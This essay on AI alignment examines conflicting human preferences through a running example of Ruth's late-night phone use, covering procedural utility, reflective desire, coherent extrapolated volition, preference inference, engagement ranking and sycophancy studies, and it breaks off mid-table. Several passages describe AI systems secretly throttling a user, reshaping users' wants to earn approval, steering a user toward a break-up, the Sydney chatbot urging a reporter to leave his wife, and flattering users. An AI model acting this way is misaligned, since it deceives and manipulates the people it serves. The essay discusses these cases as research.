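Π in the kidney formula measures something economists usually leave out. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argue that people get satisfaction or dissatisfaction from how a result comes about as well as from the result itself. They trace this to psychological needs for autonomy, respect and connection with others, and a sense of competence. A professor may be annoyed that nobody consulted her about a decision even if she would have made the same one.

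In a study of real litigants in court-ordered arbitration, with up to $800,000 at stake, each side could accept the arbitrator's award or go to trial. The size of the award affected that choice, but whether litigants thought the procedure was fair affected it much more.

People can also object to how a price comes about. In a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 82 per cent thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. Customers generally accept the same increase when the shop's costs have gone up. Frey and colleagues take this as evidence that people care about the process, but admit that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained it by the profit to which people think a shop is entitled. Similarly, when officials offered villagers money to accept an unwanted site nearby, support fell, apparently because people saw the offer as a bribe.

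An economist could reply that the process is just one more outcome. Ruth could then rank "asleep by eleven because the phone locked" and "asleep by eleven because I put it down" as separate outcomes, without circular preferences. Frey and colleagues accept that this works if "outcome" covers everything people value, but object that economists usually count only results such as money. Even on the economist's account, if Ruth would rather put the phone down herself than have it lock, an AI that records only her bedtime will miss part of what she wants, however well it learns her ranking of bedtimes.

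The kidney formula adds people's view of the outcome to their view of the process. Elias and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation in their survey, because extra transplants raised support by about the same amount whatever the scheme. Adding the two works less well in other settings. According to Frey and colleagues, litigants mind an unfair procedure more when they lose. But a fair procedure can also make losing worse. For example, a worker who gets a low bonus after a careful review has nobody else to blame.

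Some preferences about process may also be shallow. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* treats acting and doing nothing as equivalent ways of getting the same thing, and argues that switching which one leads to an option can reverse people's choice. If Ruth keeps the lock when it is on by default but declines it when she has to tap a button, her choices may be weak evidence of whether she minds being locked out.

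### What an assistant would need to know

Ruth's assistant could get her to bed by locking her phone openly, as she asked. It could also secretly slow her connection a little each night after half past ten until the videos become tedious. She would sleep more and might be pleased with herself. But if she also wants to make her own decisions, or to know what her phone is doing, the assistant would have satisfied one of her wants by violating another. Her good mood wouldn't be evidence that she approves of the method, because she wouldn't know about it.

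As an assistant becomes more capable, it can produce an outcome in more ways, and more of those ways will be hidden from people. A patient who asks for help getting a kidney sooner probably isn't asking the assistant to find a poor donor and pay him. A voter who says politicians should stop talking and act hasn't asked an AI to fake public support to hurry a bill through.

A critique of AI alignment by Meaning Labs makes a related point about making coffee. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches a person and tries to infer her goals so that it can help. Suppose she smells the beans, packs the pot with care and whistles while she adjusts the flame. A human observer would guess that she enjoys making coffee. Meaning Labs argues that such an AI would tend not to infer this and may just make coffee as fast as possible. Developers could avoid this by letting the AI's estimate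 of her goals depend on how the coffee is made, but they would have to include the process themselves, since an instruction such as "make coffee" doesn't mention it.

Before it acts, the assistant could simply ask Ruth whether she still wants the early night once she knows how it will come about. If she is surprised, she hadn't known what it required. To find out whether she wants others to bear the lock, the assistant could ask whether her support for the bill depends on her own phone being exempt. It could offer her the same bedtime by another route, such as leaving the phone with a flatmate, to see whether she objects to the lock or to going to bed. It could also keep the lock the same and vary the benefit, as the kidney study did with transplants, to see how much she would need to gain to accept it. If she would accept a locked screen for two hours' extra sleep but not for half an hour's,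 she is making an ordinary trade.

The assistant would also need to know whether she intends to sleep by eleven or only likes the idea. Her plans for the morning are better evidence than her words. If her plans show that she does intend to, and she believes only the lock will work but still refuses it, then she is means-end incoherent. That doesn't justify locking her phone in secret, because she could equally resolve the incoherence by giving up the early night. The assistant could point out the conflict and let her choose.

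Asking her has risks too, because the wording of the question may help create her answer. But it at least gives her a chance to object. Thaler's guests had that chance, because they knew where the cashews had gone and could have asked for them back.

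## Whether reflection would bring a person's wants into order

If the assistant asks Ruth at 11:20 what she wants, she answers within a few seconds. With more knowledge and more time to think, her wants might conflict less, which would give an AI a more stable target. But Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for an idealised preference are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true wants come out when they are emotional, and they might not want a calm, unhurried version of themselves to speak for them.

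### Wanting a different want to win

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts in a 1971 essay. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. A willing addict wants the drug and is content to want it. A third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, acts on whichever desire is stronger and doesn't care which it is. Ruth is like the unwilling addict. She wants to act on her desire to sleep, so on Frankfurt's account she watches videos against her own will.

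The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why the higher desire should have this authority. Ruth's wish not to want the videos is also a desire, and she could doubt it too. She might suspect that she has it only because her colleagues admire early risers, and wish she cared less what they think. If every desire needs the approval of a higher one, the series never ends, but stopping at the second desire seems arbitrary.

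Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. In a 1987 essay he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking her answer forever, but she stops once she is confident that further checks would give the same result, and stopping then is not arbitrary. He later explained identification with a desire in terms of satisfaction, meaning that the person has no interest in changing her condition.

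Rechecking is weaker evidence about a want than about a sum. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, so two checks that agree are some evidence that the answer is right. When Ruth approves for the fifth time of her wish for sleep, she may only be remembering the first four times, or she may feel satisfied because she is tired of thinking about it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary want. If Ruth loved the videos and only faintly disapproved of wanting to watch them, an assistant that always sided with the disapproval would serve her badly.

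### What a fully informed adviser would choose

Other philosophers give authority to the desires a person would have if well informed. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts. If Ruth still wanted the videos after repeatedly imagining half past six in the morning, Brandt would count that desire as rational.

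Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, who is a fully informed version of the person. On this view, a person's good is what the adviser would want her to want if the adviser were about to take her actual place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, but a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids. Railton's definition uses what the adviser would want the person to want because the adviser's own needs may differ. An adviser who knew every street in a city that was new to Ruth would not need a map, but she would want Ruth to carry one.

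To rank the lives Ruth could lead, the adviser has to know what each is like. If Ruth's future depended on only 20 yes-or-no decisions, she would have 2²⁰ possible lives, or just over a million. David Sobel argued in 1994 that even an adviser with enough memory for all of them would face a bigger problem, because some lives depend on not knowing about the others. He gives the example of an Amish person who knows little of what the wider society offers. An adviser who had already lived a thousand other lives couldn't experience that life as the Amish person does, and a description would leave out what it feels like. The adviser's memory could be wiped before each life, but she would need all the memories back at once to compare the lives, and Sobel doubted that she would then be fit to judge.

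Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser's personality raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Ruth finds parties exhausting. Her adviser would have to love parties to appreciate a sociable life from the inside and not love them to appreciate a quiet one, and no one can do both at once. If the adviser instead takes on a new personality that can appreciate every kind of life, Ruth may reasonably ask why the judgment of someone so unlike her should determine what is good for her.

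Despite these objections, information can still help in more modest ways. Ruth could spend a month in the other city before deciding about the job, and an assistant could tell her how people who made similar moves felt two years later. She would then know more about two of her possible lives without having to compare a million, though she might also want both of them more than before.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

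In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to everyone alive. He asks what task builders should give a superintelligence, assuming they could reliably give it any task. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

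Humanity's extrapolated volition is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The "thought faster" condition covers cases in which someone would find a simpler way to get what she wants if she thought about it for a week. The "people we wished we were" condition covers conflicts like Ruth's. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

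Yudkowsky uses three terms for ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong. He calls them ad hoc.

| Term | What it describes | How it could apply to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is unpredictable | After more thought she might take the job in the other city or turn it down, depending on chance |
| Muddle | The wish contradicts itself | If her phone locks she wants the videos, and if it doesn't she wishes it had |
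| Distance | The wish is hard to explain to the person as she is now | She would agree at once, or only after years of education, or would never understand it |

An adviser can be too far above the person she advises. Sobel worried that a perfected adviser might see her ordinary self much as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. In a comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, a reader suggests limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could gain herself with enough time. Such an adviser would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless.

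### Where the extrapolated wishes disagree

The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that agree. He did not expect everyone's wishes to agree, as the word can suggest. Where reflection could lead to several stable results, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them itself.

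In the original text, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

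He had doubts about parts of this before he published it. In the essay he calls it "already obsolete", because he had come to think he was confusing two projects, designing a decent world to live in and designing a starting procedure that would ask people what procedure they wanted and could then replace itself. The rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged to the first project. In a starting procedure, they might make large improvements too hard to agree on.

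Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, and suggests that a project might adopt it as the agreed aim for its second. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed that nobody should be killed by a rogue AI but differed about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. It is possible to help even someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. One could offer her all three at once and see which she takes, or work out what she would ask for if she knew her preferences were circular. If her request would depend heavily on how the circularity was explained to her, one could go back to offering all three.

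If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, Arbital advises suspecting the extrapolation method and thinking again. That is sensible when the result is that people have no shared objection to being killed. But a designer who keeps revising the method until agreement appears will eventually get it, whether or not people's wishes contain any. Arbital similarly warns that if a designer tried a dozen methods, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

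In a note he signed on the same page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism from Thomas Cederborg about one way of combining people's wishes. In that scheme everyone's extrapolated self bargains, and if the talks fail, one person picked at random decides everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, failure is then worth

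0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing. They would give up the whole future to avoid it, so the 1 per cent could take everything. He added that coherent extrapolated volition probably wasn't a good thing for people of ordinary human intelligence to try to build anyway.

### The same wants in a different order

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* doubts that anyone can yet tell whether such an extrapolation would settle down, or settle in only one place. A small example shows how it could settle in two. Nadia and Tess each want three things: a better job in another city, a home near their mother, and free evenings. The strengths of these wants are the same for both women: 3 for the job, 3 for living near their mother, and 1 for free evenings. The job and living near their mother each weaken the case for the other by 5. The job and free evenings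 each weaken the case for the other by 2. Living near their mother and free evenings each strengthen the case for the other by 1, because there would be time for visits.

Both women reflect by the same rule. They examine one want at a time, add its strength to the effect of the other wants they still hold, and drop the want if the total is below zero.

| | Nadia | Tess |
|---|---|---|
| First | The job: 3 − 5 − 2 = −4, so she drops it | Living near her mother: 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, so she drops it |
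| Second | Living near her mother: 3 + 1 = 4, so she keeps it | Free evenings: 1 − 2 = −1, so she drops them |
| Third | Free evenings: 1 + 1 = 2, so she keeps them | The job: 3, so she keeps it |

Nadia stays near her mother and Tess takes the job. Each woman's wants no longer conflict with one another. If either reconsiders the wants she dropped, one at a time, she finds no reason to take any of them back. Neither made a mistake or knew anything that the other didn't.

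One could object that they should have compared whole sets. Living near the mother with free evenings scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while the job alone scores 3, so a person who compared the two would choose the first regardless of the order in which she thought about them. But she would have to judge two whole lives side by side, and Sobel and Rosati doubt that anyone can do that. The strengths of her wants would also have to stay the same while she reflected. If the job came to matter more to Tess once she had chosen it, say 6 instead of 3, she could compare the whole sets and still keep the job.

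A reader commenting on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, and that it would be better to find what people agree on first. The example of Nadia and Tess supports this, since they wanted all the same things before they reflected and have no want in common afterwards.

Under Yudkowsky's scheme, their case would count as spread, and the AI should leave both lives open for someone like Ruth, who faces the same choice. But if her employer wants an answer by Friday, the AI can leave both open only until then.

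### Whether many end points are a problem

Ruth might have a view about how to reflect, for instance that she should think about family first. But in the example, the want considered first has to compete with all the others, so both women would then have dropped their mothers and taken the job. If Ruth noticed this, she might prefer another order, and she would have a conflict about how to settle her conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, make this point about AI systems that take meta-preferences into account. They think simple versions only move the conflict up a level, where preferences and meta-preferences can settle into many different combinations, perhaps infinitely many. They also think that coherent extrapolated volition at least aims at the right problem, but that nobody has specified it well enough to build it.

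Charlie Steiner, who favours using meta-preferences, replied in the comments that he had come to accept many end points. He expects several stable results because there are several ways to describe a person as having preferences. In his view, any process said to have only one must be putting "its thumb on the scales" somewhere. He wrote that many of the end points are good, and that people need only build a reasoning process they trust by their own standards.

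Kulveit answered that he worried less about the number of end points than about people setting up a process they don't understand and ending in a bad place. He would expect a reasonable result from humans who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but he wouldn't trust a series of increasingly powerful language models to deliberate for as long and decide how to train their successors. Steiner replied that this was fair enough.

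So they disagree less than it first seems. If Ruth would be content with either Nadia's life or Tess's, the fact that reflection could lead her to either does her no harm. But she should worry about an assistant that chooses the order of the questions. By asking about her mother first, it could send her to the other city, and she would believe she had thought it through for herself.

### What happens when people think again

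Experiments on gambles give some support to the hope that reflection reduces conflict. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke a rule they had picked, the researchers pointed this out and let them reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

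Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had met more resistance in 1974, when they gave people written arguments for and against the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a part that two gambles have in common shouldn't affect which of them a person prefers. Many people kept violating it after reading both sides. Like the people Kahneman saw dumbfounded by the two health programmes, they had noticed a conflict without resolving it. Gambles are also an easy case, because a person can see the whole inconsistency on one sheet of paper.

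Evidence about larger questions comes mostly from groups. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) tested whether participants' rankings of policies were closer to single-peaked after deliberating than before. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite.

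Suppose three people are choosing when phones should lock.

| | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Ten, eleven, midnight | Ten, eleven, midnight |
| Second person | Eleven, midnight, ten | Eleven, midnight, ten |
| Third person | Midnight, ten, eleven | Midnight, eleven, ten |

Before the discussion, one majority prefers ten o'clock over eleven, another prefers eleven over midnight, and a third prefers midnight over ten, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Afterwards, a majority prefers eleven to either alternative, although the three people still have three different favourites.

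List and his colleagues found that rankings moved towards this pattern, especially on issues that had received little public attention, but agreement about which policy was best did not generally increase. Deliberation therefore seems to make a group's preferences more orderly without making its members want the same thing. That helps a committee that has to vote, but it does less for a proposal like Yudkowsky's, under which the AI acts only on wishes that people share.

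### Reflecting with other people, or without them

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members of each group ended up closer together, but the Boulder groups moved to the left and the Colorado Springs groups to the right, so the cities finished further apart than they had begun. The groups were much more like-minded than the random samples in a Deliberative Poll, and more mixed groups might have narrowed the gap. But anyone predicting what Ruth would think after long discussion has to decide whom she would discuss it with.

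Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone "in a padded cell", so his conditions include growing up further together. He also allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might exclude some influences, such as trashy television. But then people's wishes would help decide which influences shape those same wishes. He thought a process like this could be repeated until it reached a steady state, but as Nadia and Tess show, there may be more than one.

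The history of human values is another reason to doubt that private thought could replace life among other people. The economist Robin Hanson holds that these values have changed mostly through competition, chance and social and technological change, and only a little through rational reflection. If he is right, Aristotle could have reflected in Athens for a thousand years and still defended slavery, because people changed their minds by living under different arrangements. A traditional and more hopeful view is that Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery if someone had explained to him why it was wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who examines Hanson's argument, suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought them over.

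An idealised Ruth with unlimited time would have no 7:10 train to catch and no manager expecting her at nine, so she might not care about sleep at all. Railton avoids this problem by asking what she would want for the Ruth who does have to catch the train. But this doesn't help if Don Ross is right that other people keep a person consistent, because a Ruth who withdrew to think for a thousand years would lose much of what had held her wants together. Her answer might be no more useful to the Ruth on the train than a stranger's.

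Ruth could instead reflect for a few weeks while she goes on working, visiting her mother and talking to friends who disagree with her. Yudkowsky thought that people who help a friend should extrapolate the friend's wants only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky didn't think this rule was enough for a machine that could grant any wish, but an assistant that can only block apps has power closer to a friend's. It could tell Ruth what it expects her to want after a month's thought and, if she still disagreed, not block the apps.

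## What an AI learns from people with conflicting wants

To predict what Ruth would want after a month's thought, her assistant has to start from what she says and does now. It can draw on her bedtimes, the videos she has watched, the instruction she gave it and her morning complaints. Because her wants conflict, the assistant also needs some account of how they led to what she said and did.

### Parts and the rule that combines them

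Kulveit and Hadshar describe such a person with a simple model. She has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a rule that turns what the parts want into action. One part of Ruth wants rest and another wants entertainment, and both know that the alarm will go off at half past six. Her rule may be that whichever part is stronger at the time decides.

Suppose the two parts score three possible evenings out of ten.

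| Phone off at | Score for rest | Score for entertainment | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half past eleven | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| One | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If "what Ruth wants" means what her rule produces, the assistant should let her watch until one, because entertainment is stronger at night. If it means what her parts want, they want different evenings. The assistant could also apply a better rule than hers. Multiplying the scores is one common way to model a fair bargain, and it gives half past eleven. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest a Pareto-optimal rule, under which no part could do better without another doing worse. That condition doesn't determine Ruth's bedtime, because moving between any two of these bedtimes makes one part worse off.

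To show the trouble with following the output, they imagine someone who asks an assistant to help her be more productive at work. She also gives attention to friends, family, sport and art. If she stopped caring about them, she would probably give more attention to work, at least for a while. The assistant may understand that she doesn't really want this, but it tries to make her care less about them anyway because that serves her request. A capable assistant might also work out which parts of her lie behind her requests and try to change those parts to win more approval.

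Serving the parts can go wrong in the opposite way. In another of their examples, a man asks for help choosing a holiday with his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he stays with his partner only because he is afraid of living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to cause a break-up. Even if the assistant is right about his parts, it has not given him the help he asked for.

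A better rule might avoid both results, but nobody knows whether all the parts would gain equally from more powerful reasoning. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss Andrew Critch's theorem that when parties with different beliefs share a machine, a Pareto-optimal policy gives more and more weight to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose Ruth's parts had separate beliefs, and after a late night the rest part expected a tired morning with 80 per cent probability and the entertainment part with 20 per cent. If they started with equal weight, three tired mornings after late nights would give the rest part 64 times as much weight as the entertainment part.

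A part with limited capacity has to divide its effort between forecasting and working out what it values. Ruth's wish to be a good daughter is harder to spell out than her wish to sleep, so it could lose influence however much she cared about it.

Kulveit and Hadshar argue that developers who don't choose among these targets leave the choice to the training process. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a striking story. Because the chatbot gave him one, it served him well by some definitions of alignment.

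### One behaviour, opposite goals

Whichever target the developers choose, the assistant has to infer Ruth's goals from evidence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine a person's goals. The paper models a person as a goal, R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns any goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is p(R), and an observer has to infer both p and R from it alone.

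For any planner p, they define a reversed planner, −p, which does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal. So (−p)(R) = p(−R), and it follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A planner that pursues a goal produces exactly the same behaviour as a reversed planner that works against the opposite goal. When Ruth picks up her phone at 11:20, at least three explanations fit what she does.

| Her goal | Her planner |
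|---|---|
| To stay up watching videos | Always takes the best action for her goal |
| To avoid staying up watching videos | Always takes the worst action for her goal |
| None | Produces the same behaviour whatever her goal |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each explanation can fit what she would do in every situation. If she puts the phone away when her mother visits, the observer can add that exception to the first goal and its opposite to the second.

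When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of Ruth's biases is. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation was a single character long.

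An AI may serve a person badly if it doesn't know her planner, the process that turns her goals into actions. Whatever the AI does, her behaviour is compatible with some goal by which the AI falls short of the best it could have done, and this shortfall is at least half the largest one possible.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. One such assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The standard formula for learning from preference data includes this assumption, which rules out the possibility that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants. But the formula treats a consistent mistake as a want, so if Ruth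 watches until one every work night, it implies that she prefers to.

Developers can also build in the assumption that people have a particular bias. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer both a person's goals and how steeply she discounts the future. Such a program could infer that Ruth values sleep more, but only because someone had already decided that her midnight reversal is a mistake.

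Looking inside the person might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If a computer program produced her decisions, its code could show which explanation was right. But an observer would have to be sure that a variable called "chance of winning" really stood for that.

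The theorem also applies to Ruth's complaints in the morning, since speaking is behaviour too. To use them as evidence of her goals, the assistant has to assume that she generally means what she says. That assumption is reasonable, and the theorem doesn't show that Ruth has no goals. But it does imply that a developer who claims to have learned her goals purely from data has made such assumptions without noticing.

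### Reading wants from engagement

Companies that run video apps and social media often assume that people want whatever keeps them engaged. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption could mislead even a company that cared only about its users' welfare. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

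In their model, each video has some chance p of hooking Ruth's impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her thoughtful self decides whether to continue. Each video is worth v to the thoughtful self while she is still interested and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video she stays interested with probability q. On average, if she opens the app at all,

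videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. Her thoughtful self then enjoys an average of five videos and gains 5. She loses 1 on each video after that.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Average videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | None, because she avoids the app | 0 |

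As the company makes its videos more "moreish", her sessions double in length, and then she suddenly quits. If it had instead found videos that held her thoughtful self's interest longer, with q at 0.9 and p at zero, she would also have watched ten videos, and gained 10. The company can't tell from the length of her sessions which of these it has done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

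Engagement is sometimes a good guide, though. If moreish videos are also somewhat better, so that v is 2 + 0.8p, Ruth's benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 50 per cent. After that it falls, reaching zero at about 90 per cent. The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as her real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It is also theoretical, so it can't show how often engagement misleads real companies.

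Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking was based on predictions of behaviour such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. Participants saw both sets, usually mixed together, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

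Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the recent set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking's political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its choices made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted in politics, though their small overall preference for the ranking suggests that it was not a poor guide to everything.

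Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated wants, picking the ten each person said she most wanted from the roughly twenty she had judged. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers may therefore include a wish not to hear from opponents, and reflection might not bring out the better wants that some people hope for.

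The audit looked at only a few tweets per person at one point in time. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's ranking also influenced the comparison set, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

### Systems that change the wants they serve

Following Ruth's wants over time is harder if the system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is unwell and tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but then asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but the outcome would have horrified her when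 she gave the first instruction.

They model this by letting the person's scoring of the AI's actions depend on her state of mind, which those actions can alter. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now scores being shown one at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, showing him three in a row earns

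−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so it does better by converting him. By his original standards, the total would be −300.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores should count and find a fault in each. Four of them show the range.

| Wants the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by giving her wants that are easier to satisfy |
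| Those she had at the start | The AI holds her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she has at the end | The AI can change her in any way that leaves her pleased |
| All those she might come to have, provided none would prefer the AI to do nothing | The AI may be unable to do anything |

Serving the wants a person starts with doesn't guarantee that those wants stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His assistant encourages him, he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. Making the AI plan only one step ahead would remove its reason to start a long campaign of persuasion, but it could still choose clickbait, which pleases people at once and leaves them disillusioned.

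The same numbers could describe an AI that introduced Bob to opera, which he hated at first and came to love. Most people would object less to that, so the scores alone can't show which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues use invented cases, which show what a system has an incentive to do but not how many systems do it. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

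Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and propose limits on the influence. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. At each time t, a quantity D measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. The AI must keep the running total

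J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

below a set limit, where γ is at most 1 and gives later conflict equal or less weight.

They leave the exact form of D open, but one of their suggestions is to count how often the layers rank options differently. At 11:20, Ruth's short-term wants favour videos and her other three layers favour sleep. Four layers make six pairs, and three of those pairs disagree, so D could be 3/6, or 0.5. With γ at 1, five such nights add up to 2.5. If the limit were 2, the assistant would have to reduce the conflict.

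It could do that by making the videos less tempting. It could also persuade Ruth that sleep is overrated, until all four layers favoured videos and D fell to zero. To prevent this, Kanwal and Tran add other limits: the person must not reject the outcome when she looks back on it, and the AI must not shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should also protect her ability to choose later. Looking back wouldn't protect Ruth from persuasion, since by then she would agree with the assistant. The limit on how far the assistant can shift her preferences might protect her, but only if somebody can say how her wants would have developed without it.

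Kanwal and Tran intend the limit to cover conflict that the system causes, but their formula also counts the conflict Ruth brought with her. An assistant that told her about a good job in another city would raise her score by giving her a new reason to feel torn. As Williams argued, wanting two things that can't both be had isn't a fault in itself. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a starting point and report no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether D would correspond to anything that people mind about their own conflicts.

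### Assistants that flatter

Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary training from human feedback resembles serving a person's final wants, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. An AI can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the person or sounding authoritative. If people choose the flattering answer only 55 per cent of the time, the standard formula with β = 1 scores it about 0.2 higher than the other. Training that looks only for the highest score will then favour flattery every time, although 45 per cent of the judgements went against it.

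Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 leading AI models endorsed what people said they had done. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions on average 47 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

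Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or an unflattering AI reply. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers assigned the type of AI at random, and participants answered on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
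|---|---|---|
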